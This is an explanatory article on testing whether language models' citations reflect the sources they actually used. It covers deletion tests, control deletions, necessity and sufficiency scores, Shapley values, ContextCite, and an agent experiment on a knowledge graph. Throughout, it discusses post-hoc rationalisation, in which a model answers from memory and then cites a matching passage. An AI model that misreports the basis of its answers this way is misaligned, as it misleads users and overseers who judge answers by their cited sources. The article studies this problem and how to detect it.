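# When a Language Model Keeps Its Answer After the Evidence It Cited Is Removed

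## What a model's citation claims and how deletion tests it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, often name sources for what they write, such as a numbered passage, a fact in the question or steps of reasoning. The source may have led the model to its answer, or the model may have attached it to an answer reached another way. To test whether the source led to the answer, researchers delete the source, ask the same question again and compare the answers.

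Suppose a user asks when the Seljuk Empire began. The model receives the question with five passages, answers "1037" and cites passage 2, which contains that date. Someone then deletes only passage 2 and runs the model again. It still answers "1037". A user who checked passage 2 would have found the date there, but could not have known that the model would give the same answer without it.

The example is invented, but Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) recorded a similar case in *Cited but Unused*. They asked an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, a question about the Seljuk Empire, then changed the founding date to 1866 throughout the retrieved passages and asked again. The model wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited passages 1 and 2, neither of which still contained that date.

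A model's context is the text it receives with a question. Its parametric memory is what it learned in training and can recall without the context. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most systems that cite passages use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches passages from a collection and the system adds them to the context before the model answers.

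How a citation is produced depends on the system's design. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that write an answer first and look for supporting documents afterwards. Others read the retrieved documents, answer without citations, and then find citations in a separate search. In both designs the citation cannot record how the answer came about, because it is produced later, in an independent step. A model that cites as it writes might do better, but it still produces each citation after the words it annotates. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalises this process as generating a statement from the context and the question, then generating the citation from all three. This order does not guarantee that the citation points to whatever shaped the statement.

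Wallat and colleagues therefore treat such citations as self-explanations, accounts of an answer that the model writes along with the answer. Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, is another kind of self-explanation. It raises the same suspicion, because models rely heavily on the written steps in some tasks but in others seem to write them to fit an answer they would have given anyway.

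### Support and contribution

A citation can make two claims. One is that the source supports the statement, so that anyone who reads passage 2 will find the date there. The other is that the source contributed to the statement, so that the model wrote "1037" at least partly because passage 2 was in its context. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) distinguishes whether a source could support a statement from whether it caused the statement. Automatic checkers test only for support, typically by using a classifier to judge whether the source implies the statement.

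The technical names for support and contribution are corroborative attribution and contributive attribution. Support is a relation between two texts and doesn't depend on which model wrote the output. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that if a different model had produced the same output, the same corroborating sources would still apply. That paper limits contributive attribution to a model's training data. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to the context in *ContextCite*, where the contributing sources are the parts of the context that caused the model to generate a statement.

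A passage can also contribute to a statement without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misreads a fact in its context and writes something false. No passage supports the false statement, so a search for support finds nothing, but a search for contribution would find the misread passage, which is what someone correcting the error needs.

Wallat and colleagues' definitions have become the usual reference point. *Citation correctness* means that the cited source supports the statement. *Citation faithfulness* requires more, and they set three conditions for it:

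- the cited document is among those retrieved into the context;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document causally affected the statement.

*Post-hoc rationalisation* is reaching an answer on one basis and then presenting a different basis for it. Papers on citations shorten the term to post-rationalisation. Typically, the model answers from parametric memory and then searches the passages for one to cite, perhaps only by matching words.

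In their example, a model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and another about Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document about the capital. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from that document. If it instead had "Berlin" in parametric memory and cited the document because it matched, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. The output is the same in both cases. A reader could spot the problem only if the model had cited the nightlife document, which it might pick because the word "Berlin" occurs in it. A support checker would also flag that citation, but it would pass the correct one. Abbas and colleagues make the general point that when a model chooses its citation after writing the answer, the two agree by construction.

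Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, take the goal of citing to be corroboration, rather than a claim that the cited document contributed to the answer. In one of their examples, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. By their standard the model should cite both, because a reader needs both to check the answer. But a model may well have the fact that Kinshasa is the capital in parametric memory and not use the first document. Citing that document would then help the reader but misreport where the answer came from.

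Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, take the opposite view and call the citation marker "a promise about provenance". Different instructions to the models explain part of the disagreement. Van Dort and Heuss told their model to cite only information it got from the document, and to answer without a citation when the document was irrelevant. Under that instruction, a citation on a remembered fact is plainly false. Khan and Bhuyan told their model to answer only from the passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so a model that answers from memory anyway has no way to mark the sentence as remembered.

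### What the difference means for someone checking an answer

Van Dort and Heuss describe a medical system that recalls an answer about drug interactions from training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. The harm in this is not obvious. If a pharmacist opens the document, understands it and trusts it, they have good support for the answer, wherever the system got it.

In the published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues want users to be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its sources, particularly in law and medicine, where the documents are hard to read. That judgement is sound only if the answer depends on the source. If an operator removes a cited document because it is out of date, and the citation was faithful, the answer has lost at least part of its basis and the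 operator has some reason to expect it to change. If the citation was post-rationalised, the system may keep giving the same answer with a new citation.

A model's citation also affects how many independent sources appear to support an answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who suggests an answer to the model. The model's agreement is independent corroboration if it would have given that answer anyway, but adds nothing if it gives the answer only because the user did. If the model credits the user in both cases, readers can't tell from the credit which one occurred. The same reasoning applies when the model credits a passage.

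Abbas and colleagues go further and hold that a passage cannot help confirm a claim it did not produce. This seems too strong as a general rule. If a model recalls the date 1037 from training and a passage independently gives 1037, the agreement is some evidence for the date, although the passage may have been in the training data. Selection weakens this evidence, because a model that searches five passages for a match can cite the one that agrees and skip one that gives a different date. A reader who opens only the cited passage won't see the conflict.

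### The deletion test

A reader cannot tell from one output whether a source contributed to it, so the deletion test compares outputs across different contexts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reason that if part of the context led to a response, removing it should substantially affect the response. The basic test has five steps.

1. Run the model with the full context, and record its answer and the evidence it cites.
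2. Delete the cited evidence. Leave the question, the instructions and the other passages as they were.
3. Run the model afresh on the reduced context, so that it cannot see its earlier answer.
4. Compare the new answer with the original one.
5. Go back to the full context, delete a similar amount of other text instead, and compare again. This is the control deletion.

An experimenter can delete text by cutting it out or by replacing it with a placeholder. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this a design choice, and they cut the text out. Either way, the deletion has to remove every copy of the information. Abbas and colleagues found that their first substitution runs had changed dates in the bodies of passages but not in the titles, where the model could still read the true value. Correcting this roughly halved their estimate of how often the models answered from memory.

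Many systems sample their words, so a rerun on identical input may give a different answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore run the model four times without the source. If the original answer was not the one the source pointed to, they count the source as non-influential. If it was, they count the source as influential when at most one rerun gives the same answer and non-influential when three or four do, and they leave the case unscored when exactly two do. Under this rule, passage 2 in the Seljuk example would be non-influential if three of the four reruns gave "1037".

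The result of a deletion test can depend on how the answers are compared. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) asked a small model whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly identified both as American and cited exactly the two documents that the dataset's makers had marked as evidence. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn and scored the effect from 0 to 1 by the change in the answer's wording and in its list of citations. One of the two cited documents scored below their cut-off for influence, while seven of the eight uncited documents reached it.

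The scoring is weak evidence for this apparent mismatch between citation and influence. The cut-off was the median score for that question, and the ten scores averaged 0.97. Even the lowest must therefore have been about 0.65 or more, so removing the supposedly weak document also changed the output considerably. The score also doesn't distinguish a reworded answer from a different one. Testing whether an answer survives deletion requires comparing what the answer asserts before and after.

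The control deletion is needed because removing any text can disturb a model. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) studied an agent, a model that carries out its own searches, on a network of linked facts. They removed what the agent had cited and started a fresh agent on the same question. In separate runs, they removed an equally large random set of uncited material. The random removals alone changed the output on about 31% of questions in their basic agent system. Removing cited material changed the output much more often, but without the control, all of those changes would have looked like evidence that the citations mattered. Khan and Bhuyan conclude from their own experiments that anyone who edits an input and counts changed outputs should also report how often the output changes without an edit, and should show that this baseline is zero rather than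 assume it.

*Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) gives a clear example of answers that depend on a source. It covers 64 questions that a model had earlier answered correctly with a certain passage and incorrectly without it. The model answered each question three more times with the passage and three more times without it. For 59 of the questions, a control test instead deleted the passage closest in length that did not contain the reference answer. A question counted as correct if the model was right in most of its runs. The model got 63 of the 64 questions right with every passage in place and 57 of the 59 after the control deletion, but only 9 of the 64 after theSelected passage was deleted. The selection of questions favoured this pattern, so the results do not show how common such dependence is, but neither chance nor the loss of text alone explains it here.

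Deletion tests necessity: whether the answer changes when the evidence goes. The companion test for sufficiency keeps the cited evidence, removes the rest, and looks at whether the answer stays. Chuang and colleagues measure both with the probability p that the model assigns to its original statement r. With C for the full context and E for the cited sentences, the scores are

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

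sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

A large necessity score means that removing the cited sentences made the statement much less likely. A sufficiency score near zero or above means that the cited sentences alone keep the statement about as likely as before. In the Seljuk example, passage 2 would probably be sufficient but not necessary. But sufficiency is weak evidence that the model used the passage, since a model that had memorized the date would keep its answer with passage 2 alone even if it ignored the passage.

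If deleting the cited passage changes the answer and control deletions do not, the answer depended on that passage. If the answer stays the same, the model could reach it without the passage, but it may still have used the passage the first time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their measure captures dependence, not what happens inside the model, so it counts a source that merely reinforces an answer as non-influential. Wallat and colleagues' account of faithfulness also allows for this. When the relevant information in a faithfully cited document changes, they expect the model either to change its statement or to reach the same statement another way, such as from a second document or its own memory. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that inputs and outputs can never settle the question and that one has to look at the model's internal computation. In the Seljuk example, two explanations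 remain possible after the deletion. The model may have had 1037 in memory all along, or it may have read the date in passage 2 on the first run and found it somewhere else on the second.

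## Why an answer can survive the loss of its evidence

If the model in the Seljuk example still answers "1037" without passage 2, there are at least five possible reasons:

- Another passage states the same date.
- The model has the date in parametric memory.
- A surface cue gives the answer away, such as the only date left in the context, or the model guesses correctly.
- The model used passage 2 on the first run and reached the date by a new route on the second.
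- Passage 2 never mattered to the answer.

More than one of these can hold at once, since the new route may itself run through memory or another passage.

### What can replace the deleted evidence

Long documents can state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated facts in benchmark questions about long reports, papers and slides. In 19.5% of the 154 questions in their main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared somewhere that the dataset's makers had not marked. A language model searched for the copies, and human reviewers found that it had missed some. Corrected for these misses, the figure is 30% or a little more. Copies were most common for questions about financial reports (14 of 26).

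Retrieval tends to return copies of a fact together, because every page that states the fact is relevant to the search. For half of the questions with a copy on another page, the top five results of a standard keyword search contained both the marked page and a copy. Deleting one leaves the model with the other. Across four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers about repeated facts stayed correct when Yuan and colleagues masked only the marked region, but not when they masked every copy.

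The remaining passages can also imply an answer that none of them states. If one passage says the Seljuk Empire ended in 1194 and another says it lasted 157 years, a model can subtract and get 1037. A search of those passages for "1037" would find nothing.

Memory is harder to inspect, because a model's ability to answer from memory is poor evidence that it did so. Abbas and colleagues put false values into passages to see whether the answers of six models would follow, and also asked the models the same questions with no context. Without context, the models produced the original value for 10% to 60% of the claims that had followed the edited passages, depending on the model. Models therefore often hold an answer in memory but still use the context when the two disagree. For example, Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without context, but its answer followed the edited passage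 for 191 of them.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can write entirely from memory and still appear faithful to a retrieved document if that document overlaps with its training data.

Instructions also affect whether a model falls back on what it learned in training. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that one model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no context. When told to answer only from the context and given three true but irrelevant passages, the same model declined to answer in all 147 runs. Under such an instruction, deleting the evidence may turn an answer into a refusal even when the model could answer correctly without it.

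A model can use a surface cue to answer a question without doing the work that the question seems to require. Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, trained small models on chains of records, in which one record points to a second, the second points to a third, and the third holds the answer. When Allchin hid the rest of the chain, the models could no longer follow it to the answer, but they often answered correctly by copying the only value still visible.

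Guessing is most likely to reproduce the original answer when there are few possible answers. A model that picks "yes" or "no" at random will repeat its original answer in half of all reruns, and will repeat it in all of four reruns about one time in sixteen.

Finally, the evidence may have contributed nothing. In a second benchmark, Yuan and colleagues found that a third of the questions had marked evidence, such as a table's caption, that stated no required fact. A model that cites such a caption will keep its answer without it. Even relevant evidence is often unnecessary. In *CoverSynth*, Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026) generated questions along with the pieces of text that should answer them, and gave Claude Opus 5 only those pieces. Where the model could answer, they removed one piece at a time. It then failed in only 49% to 67% of cases, depending on the document collection. In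 the rest, it could have relied on memory, a guess or the remaining pieces, and the test doesn't show which.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Because a model may answer differently each time, it is useful to define the two properties as probabilities. For a piece of evidence E:

N(E) = the probability that the answer changes when an experimenter removes E

S(E) = the probability that the answer stays the same when the experimenter keeps only E

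The question and the instructions stay in place throughout. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) estimate necessity and sufficiency by making the change, running the model three times, and dividing the number of changed (or unchanged) answers by the number of valid responses. With three valid responses, a score can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so it is a coarse measure for any single case.

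Necessity has to be compared with how often the answer changes when nothing is edited, and sufficiency depends on what else stays in place. In one task, Pawar and colleagues have a model match clients to financial advisers. They keep the list of advisers in every run because there is no decision to make without it. A high sufficiency score then means that one fact about the client was enough given that list.

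Counting answers also misses smaller effects, which the log-probability scores of Chuang and colleagues can detect. Suppose removing a passage lowers the probability of "1037" from 0.99 to 0.6. A model that always outputs its most likely answer will still output "1037", so the counted necessity is 0, even though the passage made that answer more likely.

### A worked example with two passages

Suppose a model has no relevant memory and its context contains two passages, A and B. Let v be 1 if the model gives its original answer and 0 if it does not. In one case, either passage is enough because both give the date the empire began. In the other, the model needs both because A gives the date the empire ended and B gives how long it lasted.

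| Passages in the context | Either is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If either passage is enough for the model to give its answer, deleting only A or only B has an effect of 0, but deleting both has an effect of 1. A tester who deletes one passage at a time would conclude that neither matters. If the model needs both, deleting either one has an effect of 1.

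It is tempting to combine these effects into one fair score for each passage. The standard way to do so is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Add the passages to an empty context one at a time, note how much each addition changes v, and average over all possible orders. With two passages there are two orders, so

Shapley value of A = ½ [v(A only) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B only)]

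If either passage is enough, A's Shapley value is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½, because adding A makes a difference only when it comes first. If the model needs both, the value is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½, because adding A makes a difference only when it comes second. B also gets ½ in each case. The Shapley values are therefore the same whether the two passages duplicate each other or depend on each other.

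In this example, the formula's first bracket is A's sufficiency and its second is A's necessity, so the Shapley value is their average. It is therefore 1/2 both when A is sufficient but not necessary and when A is necessary but not sufficient.

An interaction score keeps the information that averaging loses. It compares the effect of having both passages with the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = v(A and B) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

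This gives a score of −1 when either passage alone is enough and +1 when the model needs both. A negative score indicates redundancy and a positive one indicates joint need.

Now suppose the model also has the date in memory and will answer from it. It gives the original answer in all four contexts, so every entry in both columns becomes 1.

| Measure | Either is enough, no memory | Needs both, no memory | Either case, with memory |
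|---|---|---|---|
| N(A) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S(A) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| N(A and B together) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Interaction of A and B | −1 | +1 | 0 |

When a model answers from memory, it gives the same answer whichever passages are deleted. Deletions therefore can't show whether the passages each repeat the answer, imply it only together, or are about something else. The sufficiency of 1 is also uninformative, because the model would give the same answer without the passages.

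In principle, memory could count as a third source with its own Shapley value. Three sources can be added in six orders, and in each order the source that first makes the answer possible gets the credit. If A, B and memory are each enough alone, each comes first in two orders and gets ⅓. If memory is enough alone but A and B work only as a pair, memory makes the answer possible in four orders and gets ⅔, while A and B get ⅙ each. Computing these values requires runs in which the model has no memory of the date, and deleting text from the context doesn't remove that memory. Invented names, discussed below, are a rough substitute.

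The model may also recall the date from memory in only some runs. If it does so in 30% of runs, deleting both passages changes the answer in only 70% of runs.

### ContextCite and what followed it

Testing every combination of deletions is practical for two passages but soon becomes impossible as the number of passages grows. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to retrieved documents and notes that computing them exactly is feasible only for small numbers of documents. Five documents have 32 possible subsets, while a context of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹.

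ContextCite, the 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, was an early way around this for language models. It estimates influence from a small random sample of deletions:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Delete each sentence with probability one half, and repeat this to get 32 or more different reduced contexts.
3. For each reduced context, record the probability that the model assigns to its original statement.
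4. Fit a linear equation that predicts this probability from which sentences are present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter to any one statement. A small number of runs can therefore be enough. In one example, 32 deletions gave a good fit for a context of 98 sentences, though this still takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer once.

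Random deletion has an advantage over removing one sentence at a time because any two sentences disappear together in about a quarter of the runs. Those runs can show what happens when both copies of a fact are gone, but a linear equation cannot represent the result. A linear equation fitted to the four outcomes for A and B above, without the LASSO penalty, gives each passage a weight of ½ in both cases, as the Shapley value does. Its prediction for each of the four outcomes is off by ¼.

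Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their method to struggle when many sources contain the same information. To detect a poor fit, they suggest setting aside a few deletions and checking whether the equation predicts their effects. The scores resemble Shapley values because the equation is similar to the one used in Kernel SHAP, an older method that weights the runs so that its scores estimate Shapley values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead weight all runs equally, and found that this picked out more influential sentences, especially with few deletions.

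They describe two further problems that affect any test based on deletion. First, removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. In "Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the first sentence may make "he" refer to someone mentioned earlier. Second, a statement can depend on the context indirectly. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the age follows from the birth year already in the answer, so deleting the source of the birth year may not change the stated age.

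Later tests confirmed the difficulty with copies. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on documents in which they knew where each fact appeared. The marked block of text had an average rank of 2.7 when the fact had no copy, but when it had one, the block ranked 13th and received about a third of the score. All the copies together scored about as much as a block that is the only source, which shows that ContextCite had divided the credit for the fact among the places that stated it.

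Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could separate claims that followed the context from claims that came from memory. It scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They explain that removing a passage withdraws support from every possible answer at once, without forcing the model to choose between them. If other evidence or memory is available, the answer's probability barely drops, wherever the answer came from. ContextCite estimates how much each sentence contributes in a given context, so this isn't quite a failure of the method, but that estimate turns out to be a poor guide to where a claim came from.

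Newer methods have gone in three directions, one of which is to look for interactions between inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where separate scores for each word don't show that "never" and "fails" cancel out. SPEX searches for influential combinations among about 1,000 inputs, while earlier interaction methods could handle about 20.

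SPEX needs many runs of the model, about 20,000 for 100 inputs according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). ProxySPEX needs roughly a tenth as many, because it first trains a stand-in for the model that takes little compute to run, then looks for interactions in the stand-in. In a case study on image classification, Butler and colleagues distinguish between training images that are worth more together than apart and images that repeat each other. We need to make the same distinction for passages A and B.

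A second approach, in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), scores a passage by the information it adds about the output when the rest of the context is already known. This stops repetition from inflating a source's importance.

It also recreates the original problem. In one example, two people tell a traveller to turn left, a third says to turn right, and the traveller turns left. Sengupta and colleagues want most of the credit to go to the first person and almost none to the second, who only repeated the advice. But they also prove that exact duplicates each score zero because neither adds anything to the other, so neither person who said to turn left would get any credit.

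Shapley values are also used to divide credit among sources in AI search. *MaxShapley* (2025) breaks an answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point, and, for any subset of sources, counts only the best-supporting source for each point. This makes exact Shapley values quick to compute and handles overlap between sources sensibly. The scores measure support, so they may be a fair basis for crediting publishers, but they are not evidence of which source the model used.

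### Why no rerun can identify the source

The better methods can show that two passages are redundant, but not which one the model used for its original answer. Suppose that two models receive passages A and B, which both state 1037, and that both models answer "1037" and cite A. One model took the date from A. The other took it from B, then cited A because it matched. Both models still answer "1037" from the remaining passage when either A or B is removed, and both fail when neither passage is left. Their answers are the same in every run, even though only the first model's citation was faithful.

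Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions a tester might ask: whether a particular region was necessary, whether the answer depended on the fact at all, and which copy of the fact the model read. A tester can answer the first by masking that region and the second by masking every copy, but no combination of masks can show which copy the model read.

Allchin reaches the same conclusion from experiments with planted copies. Researchers cannot tell from the answer which of several equally good records the model used, but they can find the set it could have used by deleting records. This requires testing whether each record is enough on its own to produce the answer, as well as whether the model keeps the answer without it.

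An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the citation was unfaithful. No answer the model gives after a single deletion could violate the condition that Wallat and colleagues set. If the answer changes, the condition holds, and if it stays the same, the model may have switched to other evidence or to memory, which the condition allows a faithful model to do.

Finding a second copy explains how a faithful model could have kept its answer. It also doesn't show that the citation was accurate, because the model that read B and cited A had the same two copies available.

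Editing the evidence instead of deleting it is of limited help. If a tester changes the date in A alone, the passages disagree where they originally did not, so the date the model reports shows how it settles a conflict. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own substitutions, a model might use a passage and still keep its answer when that passage is edited.

### Tests for a single case

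For one answer with one citation, the following tests rule out explanations in a sensible order. Each should use several runs.

1. Repeat the original run with nothing changed, to see how often the answer varies by itself.
2. Run a control deletion, using a passage of similar length that neither states nor implies the answer.
3. Delete only the cited item.
4. Delete every item that states the fact, including titles, captions and tables, and compare with a control deletion of the same total size.
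5. Ask the question closed-book, with no supporting context.
6. Replace the names in the question and the passages with invented ones, so that memory cannot help. Run this version with all the passages, then again without those that state the fact.

Finding every copy for test 4 is difficult to automate. Yuan and colleagues' search for key words and numbers found 88% of the pages that held copies, but only a quarter of the pages it flagged held one. Having a model check each candidate raised that share to 68%, after a reviewer's corrections, but the search then found only 55% of the copies. For a single case with a handful of passages, reading them all is better.

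The closed-book run needs its own instruction. A model told to answer only from the context may refuse when there is none, as *In RAG We Trust?* showed with irrelevant passages, so the tester has to ask it to answer from what it learned in training. This makes the comparison slightly unequal, because the instruction has changed along with the context.

In the invented version, the Seljuk Empire might become the "Tarvon Empire". Its rulers and cities would also get new names, since a famous ruler's name would identify the empire.

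| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The answer varies a lot when nothing has changed | A single rerun means little. Compare how often each answer appears. |
| The control deletion changes the answer as often as deleting the cited item | The change is no evidence that the cited item mattered. |
| Deleting the cited item changes the answer and the control does not | The answer depended on the cited item. Whether the item supports the answer needs a separate check. |
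| The answer survives loss of the cited item but not loss of every copy | The answer depended on the fact being in the context. Which copy the model used remains unknown. |
| The answer survives loss of every copy, and the closed-book answer is the same | Memory could have supplied the answer, and so could a guess if there are few options. |
| The answer survives loss of every copy, but the closed-book run fails | Look for a missed copy, a surface cue or passages that jointly imply the answer. |
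| With invented names, the model answers from the full context but not without the passages that state the fact | The model can read the answer from the passages. If the real-name answer survived the same deletion, memory is the likely reason. |
| With invented names, the answer survives even without those passages | Memory is an unlikely reason. Suspect a cue, a guess or an inference from what remains. |
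| With invented names, the model fails even with the full context | The model may not have been able to get the answer from the passages at all. |

The model may also lose its answer in test 3 but pass the closed-book test. This means it could produce the answer without sources but did not do so in test 3, perhaps because of its instructions. Under those instructions the answer depended on the cited item, so this result supports the citation.

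The last row of the table is the strongest evidence these tests can produce against a citation. If a model cannot find the founding date of the Tarvon Empire in a passage that plainly states it, it probably did not find the Seljuk date by reading the original version of that passage. This inference is weaker if the invented names confused the model, which the tester can check by asking it for another fact from the renamed passages.

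## Experiments that delete the sources a model cited

Terrenzi and colleagues ran several of these tests on a set of questions, using an agent that explores a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities such as people, films and places, and this one also had passages of text attached to the entities. The agent searches for an entity, follows links to its neighbours and reads passages. When it submits an answer, it lists the entities, links and passages it cites.

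The 30 questions came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of questions that should require combining two or more facts. Twelve have a clear chain of facts leading to the answer. Another twelve come with similar paragraphs that suggest plausible but wrong routes, and the other six require comparing entities or combining facts about several of them. The graph covered the paragraphs for all 30 questions and had 1,815 entities.

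Terrenzi and colleagues excluded from the deletion tests the five questions that Mistral Small 4, the model behind the agent, answered correctly closed-book, which left 25. This reduces the role of memory but doesn't eliminate it, because a model that fails a two-step question may still know the answer to one of the steps. If it knows where a director was born but not that they directed the film in the question, it needs only the director's name from the graph.

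They tested three designs of agent:

- The basic agent could cite whatever it chose when it submitted its answer.
- The visited-only agent had to rephrase its answer if it cited an entity it had not visited.
- The evidence-first agent had to submit its evidence, and pass a check on it, before it could answer.

For each question, the researchers altered the graph based on what the agent had visited and cited the first time, then started a fresh agent on the altered graph. The table shows how many of the 25 questions each agent answered correctly, with the number of its originally correct answers that stayed correct in brackets.

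| Graph given to the fresh agent | Basic | Visited-only | Evidence-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (original run) | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Cited entities removed | 9 (6 of 19) | 10 (7 of 18) | 8 (7 of 20) |
| Random uncited material removed | 21 (18 of 19) | 20 (15.7 of 18) | 19 (16.3 of 20) |
| Only cited entities kept | 17 (14 of 19) | 6 (5 of 18) | 7 (7 of 20) |
| All entities kept, text of uncited ones hidden | 18 (18 of 19) | 16 (15 of 18) | 15 (15 of 20) |
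| Visited but uncited entities removed | 17 (17 of 19) | 15 (13 of 18) | 17 (15 of 20) |
| Text and descriptions of visited but uncited entities hidden | 18 (16 of 19) | 13 (12 of 18) | 15 (12 of 20) |

The fractions in the row for random removal are averages, presumably over several random draws.

### Removing what the agent cited

Without the entities it had cited, the basic agent answered 9 questions correctly instead of 19. Of those 9, it had originally answered 6 correctly and 3 incorrectly. When random entities were removed instead, 18 of the original 19 answers remained correct.

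With only 19 questions, the survival rate is uncertain. The model kept 6 of its 19 answers (32%) after the cited entities were deleted, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 54%. It kept 18 of 19 after random material was deleted, with an interval of roughly 75% to 99%. The intervals don't overlap, so the cited entities clearly mattered more than the random material.

It is less clear why the cited entities mattered. Deleting an entity from a graph also deletes its links, which the agent may need to reach other entities. Suppose a question asks where the director of a certain film was born. Deleting the film removes both the fact that names the director and the agent's route to the director. If the agent loses the answer after a deletion, it needed the deleted entity, but possibly only as a route rather than as evidence.

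The random control doesn't settle this, because most random material lies off the route to the answer. Terrenzi and colleagues also describe the control as removing passages in one place and as removing entities in another. A stricter control would remove the same number of entities that the agent visited but didn't cite, choosing ones with about as many links as the cited entities.

The six unchanged answers don't establish post-hoc rationalisation, since the fresh agent could have found the same fact elsewhere in the graph. If it cited a different passage stating the fact in the second run, the graph held a substitute for the deleted one. The published results don't include those citations, only whether the answers changed and whether they were correct.

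### Keeping only what the agent cited

The reverse test removed everything except the cited entities. The basic agent kept 14 of its 19 correct answers, so its citations were enough for most of those questions. When Terrenzi and colleagues left the graph whole and hid only the text of uncited entities, the agent kept 18, as many as after random removal. They conclude that the graph's structure, meaning which entities exist and how they connect, guides the agent even where it can't read the text.

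The links in this graph also contain facts, because the graph was built from the dataset's evidence statements, each of which links two entities by a relation, such as a film to its director. A link to an uncited entity can therefore contain a fact that the answer requires. The agent could also cite links, but a link needs an entity at each end. If the agent cited a link and only one of its two entities, keeping only the cited entities would have deleted the link too. Some of the five answers may therefore have been lost because of how the test worked, rather than because the citations were incomplete.

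The basic agent visited about 12 entities per question and cited about 2. Terrenzi and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is not a fault in itself, because a search tool may show the agent an entity that it never uses. Removing the ten or so visited but uncited entities left 17 of the 19 correct answers and changed the output on 32% of questions. Random removal left 18 correct answers and changed the output on 31%. The uncited entities therefore made almost no measurable difference for this agent, although Terrenzi and colleagues conclude from their results as a whole that uncited context matters.

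The results for the restricted agents give their view more support. When the experimenters hid the text and descriptions of the visited but uncited entities, the evidence-first agent kept only 12 of its 20 correct answers, compared with about 16 after random removal. The visited-only agent kept 12 of 18, also compared with about 16. Oddly, both agents lost more correct answers when this material was hidden than when the entities were removed completely. Terrenzi and colleagues attribute this to the missing descriptions, but removing an entity removes its description too. A likelier reason is that one passage can belong to several entities, so hiding the text of an uncited entity may also have hidden text that supported a cited one.

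### Whether submitting evidence first helps

Requiring an agent to submit its evidence before its answer did not appear to make the evidence list more complete. The evidence-first agent cited 1.8 entities and 1.3 passages per question, against 1.9 and 1.6 for the basic agent. When given only the entities it had cited, the evidence-first agent kept 7 of 20 correct answers (an interval of roughly 18% to 57%), while the basic agent kept 14 of 19 (51% to 88%). About a third of answers survived the removal of the cited entities in both designs, so the evidence-first agent's answers were no more dependent on those entities.

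The evidence-first agent may have had another handicap in this test, because it had to pass a check on its evidence in a graph that typically held only two entities. The visited-only agent, which also faced a check, did just as badly, and both recovered to 15 surviving answers when the other entities and their links were restored. There is no sign in these results that submitting evidence first produced more complete citations, but they don't show that it produced worse ones. We also can't tell from the order of submission when the agent settled on its answer, because it has finished exploring by the time it submits evidence and may already have an answer in mind.

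Chuang and colleagues instead use deletion during training, to teach a model which sentences to cite. Their reward for a citation is the sum of the necessity and sufficiency scores defined earlier. The term for the full context cancels out, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The reward is high when the cited sentences make the statement likely and the rest of the context does not. Suppose a context contains two copies of a date. With either copy, the model gives the statement a probability of 0.9, and with neither, 0.01. The reward for citing one copy is log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0. The reward for citing both is log 0.9 − log 0.01, or about 4.5. The reward therefore favours citing every copy. Readers would then have a fuller list of possible sources for the statement, but they wouldn't know which copy the model used. If the model has memorised the date, the statement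 stays likely without either copy, so no citation gets a high reward.

### Deleting one document at a time

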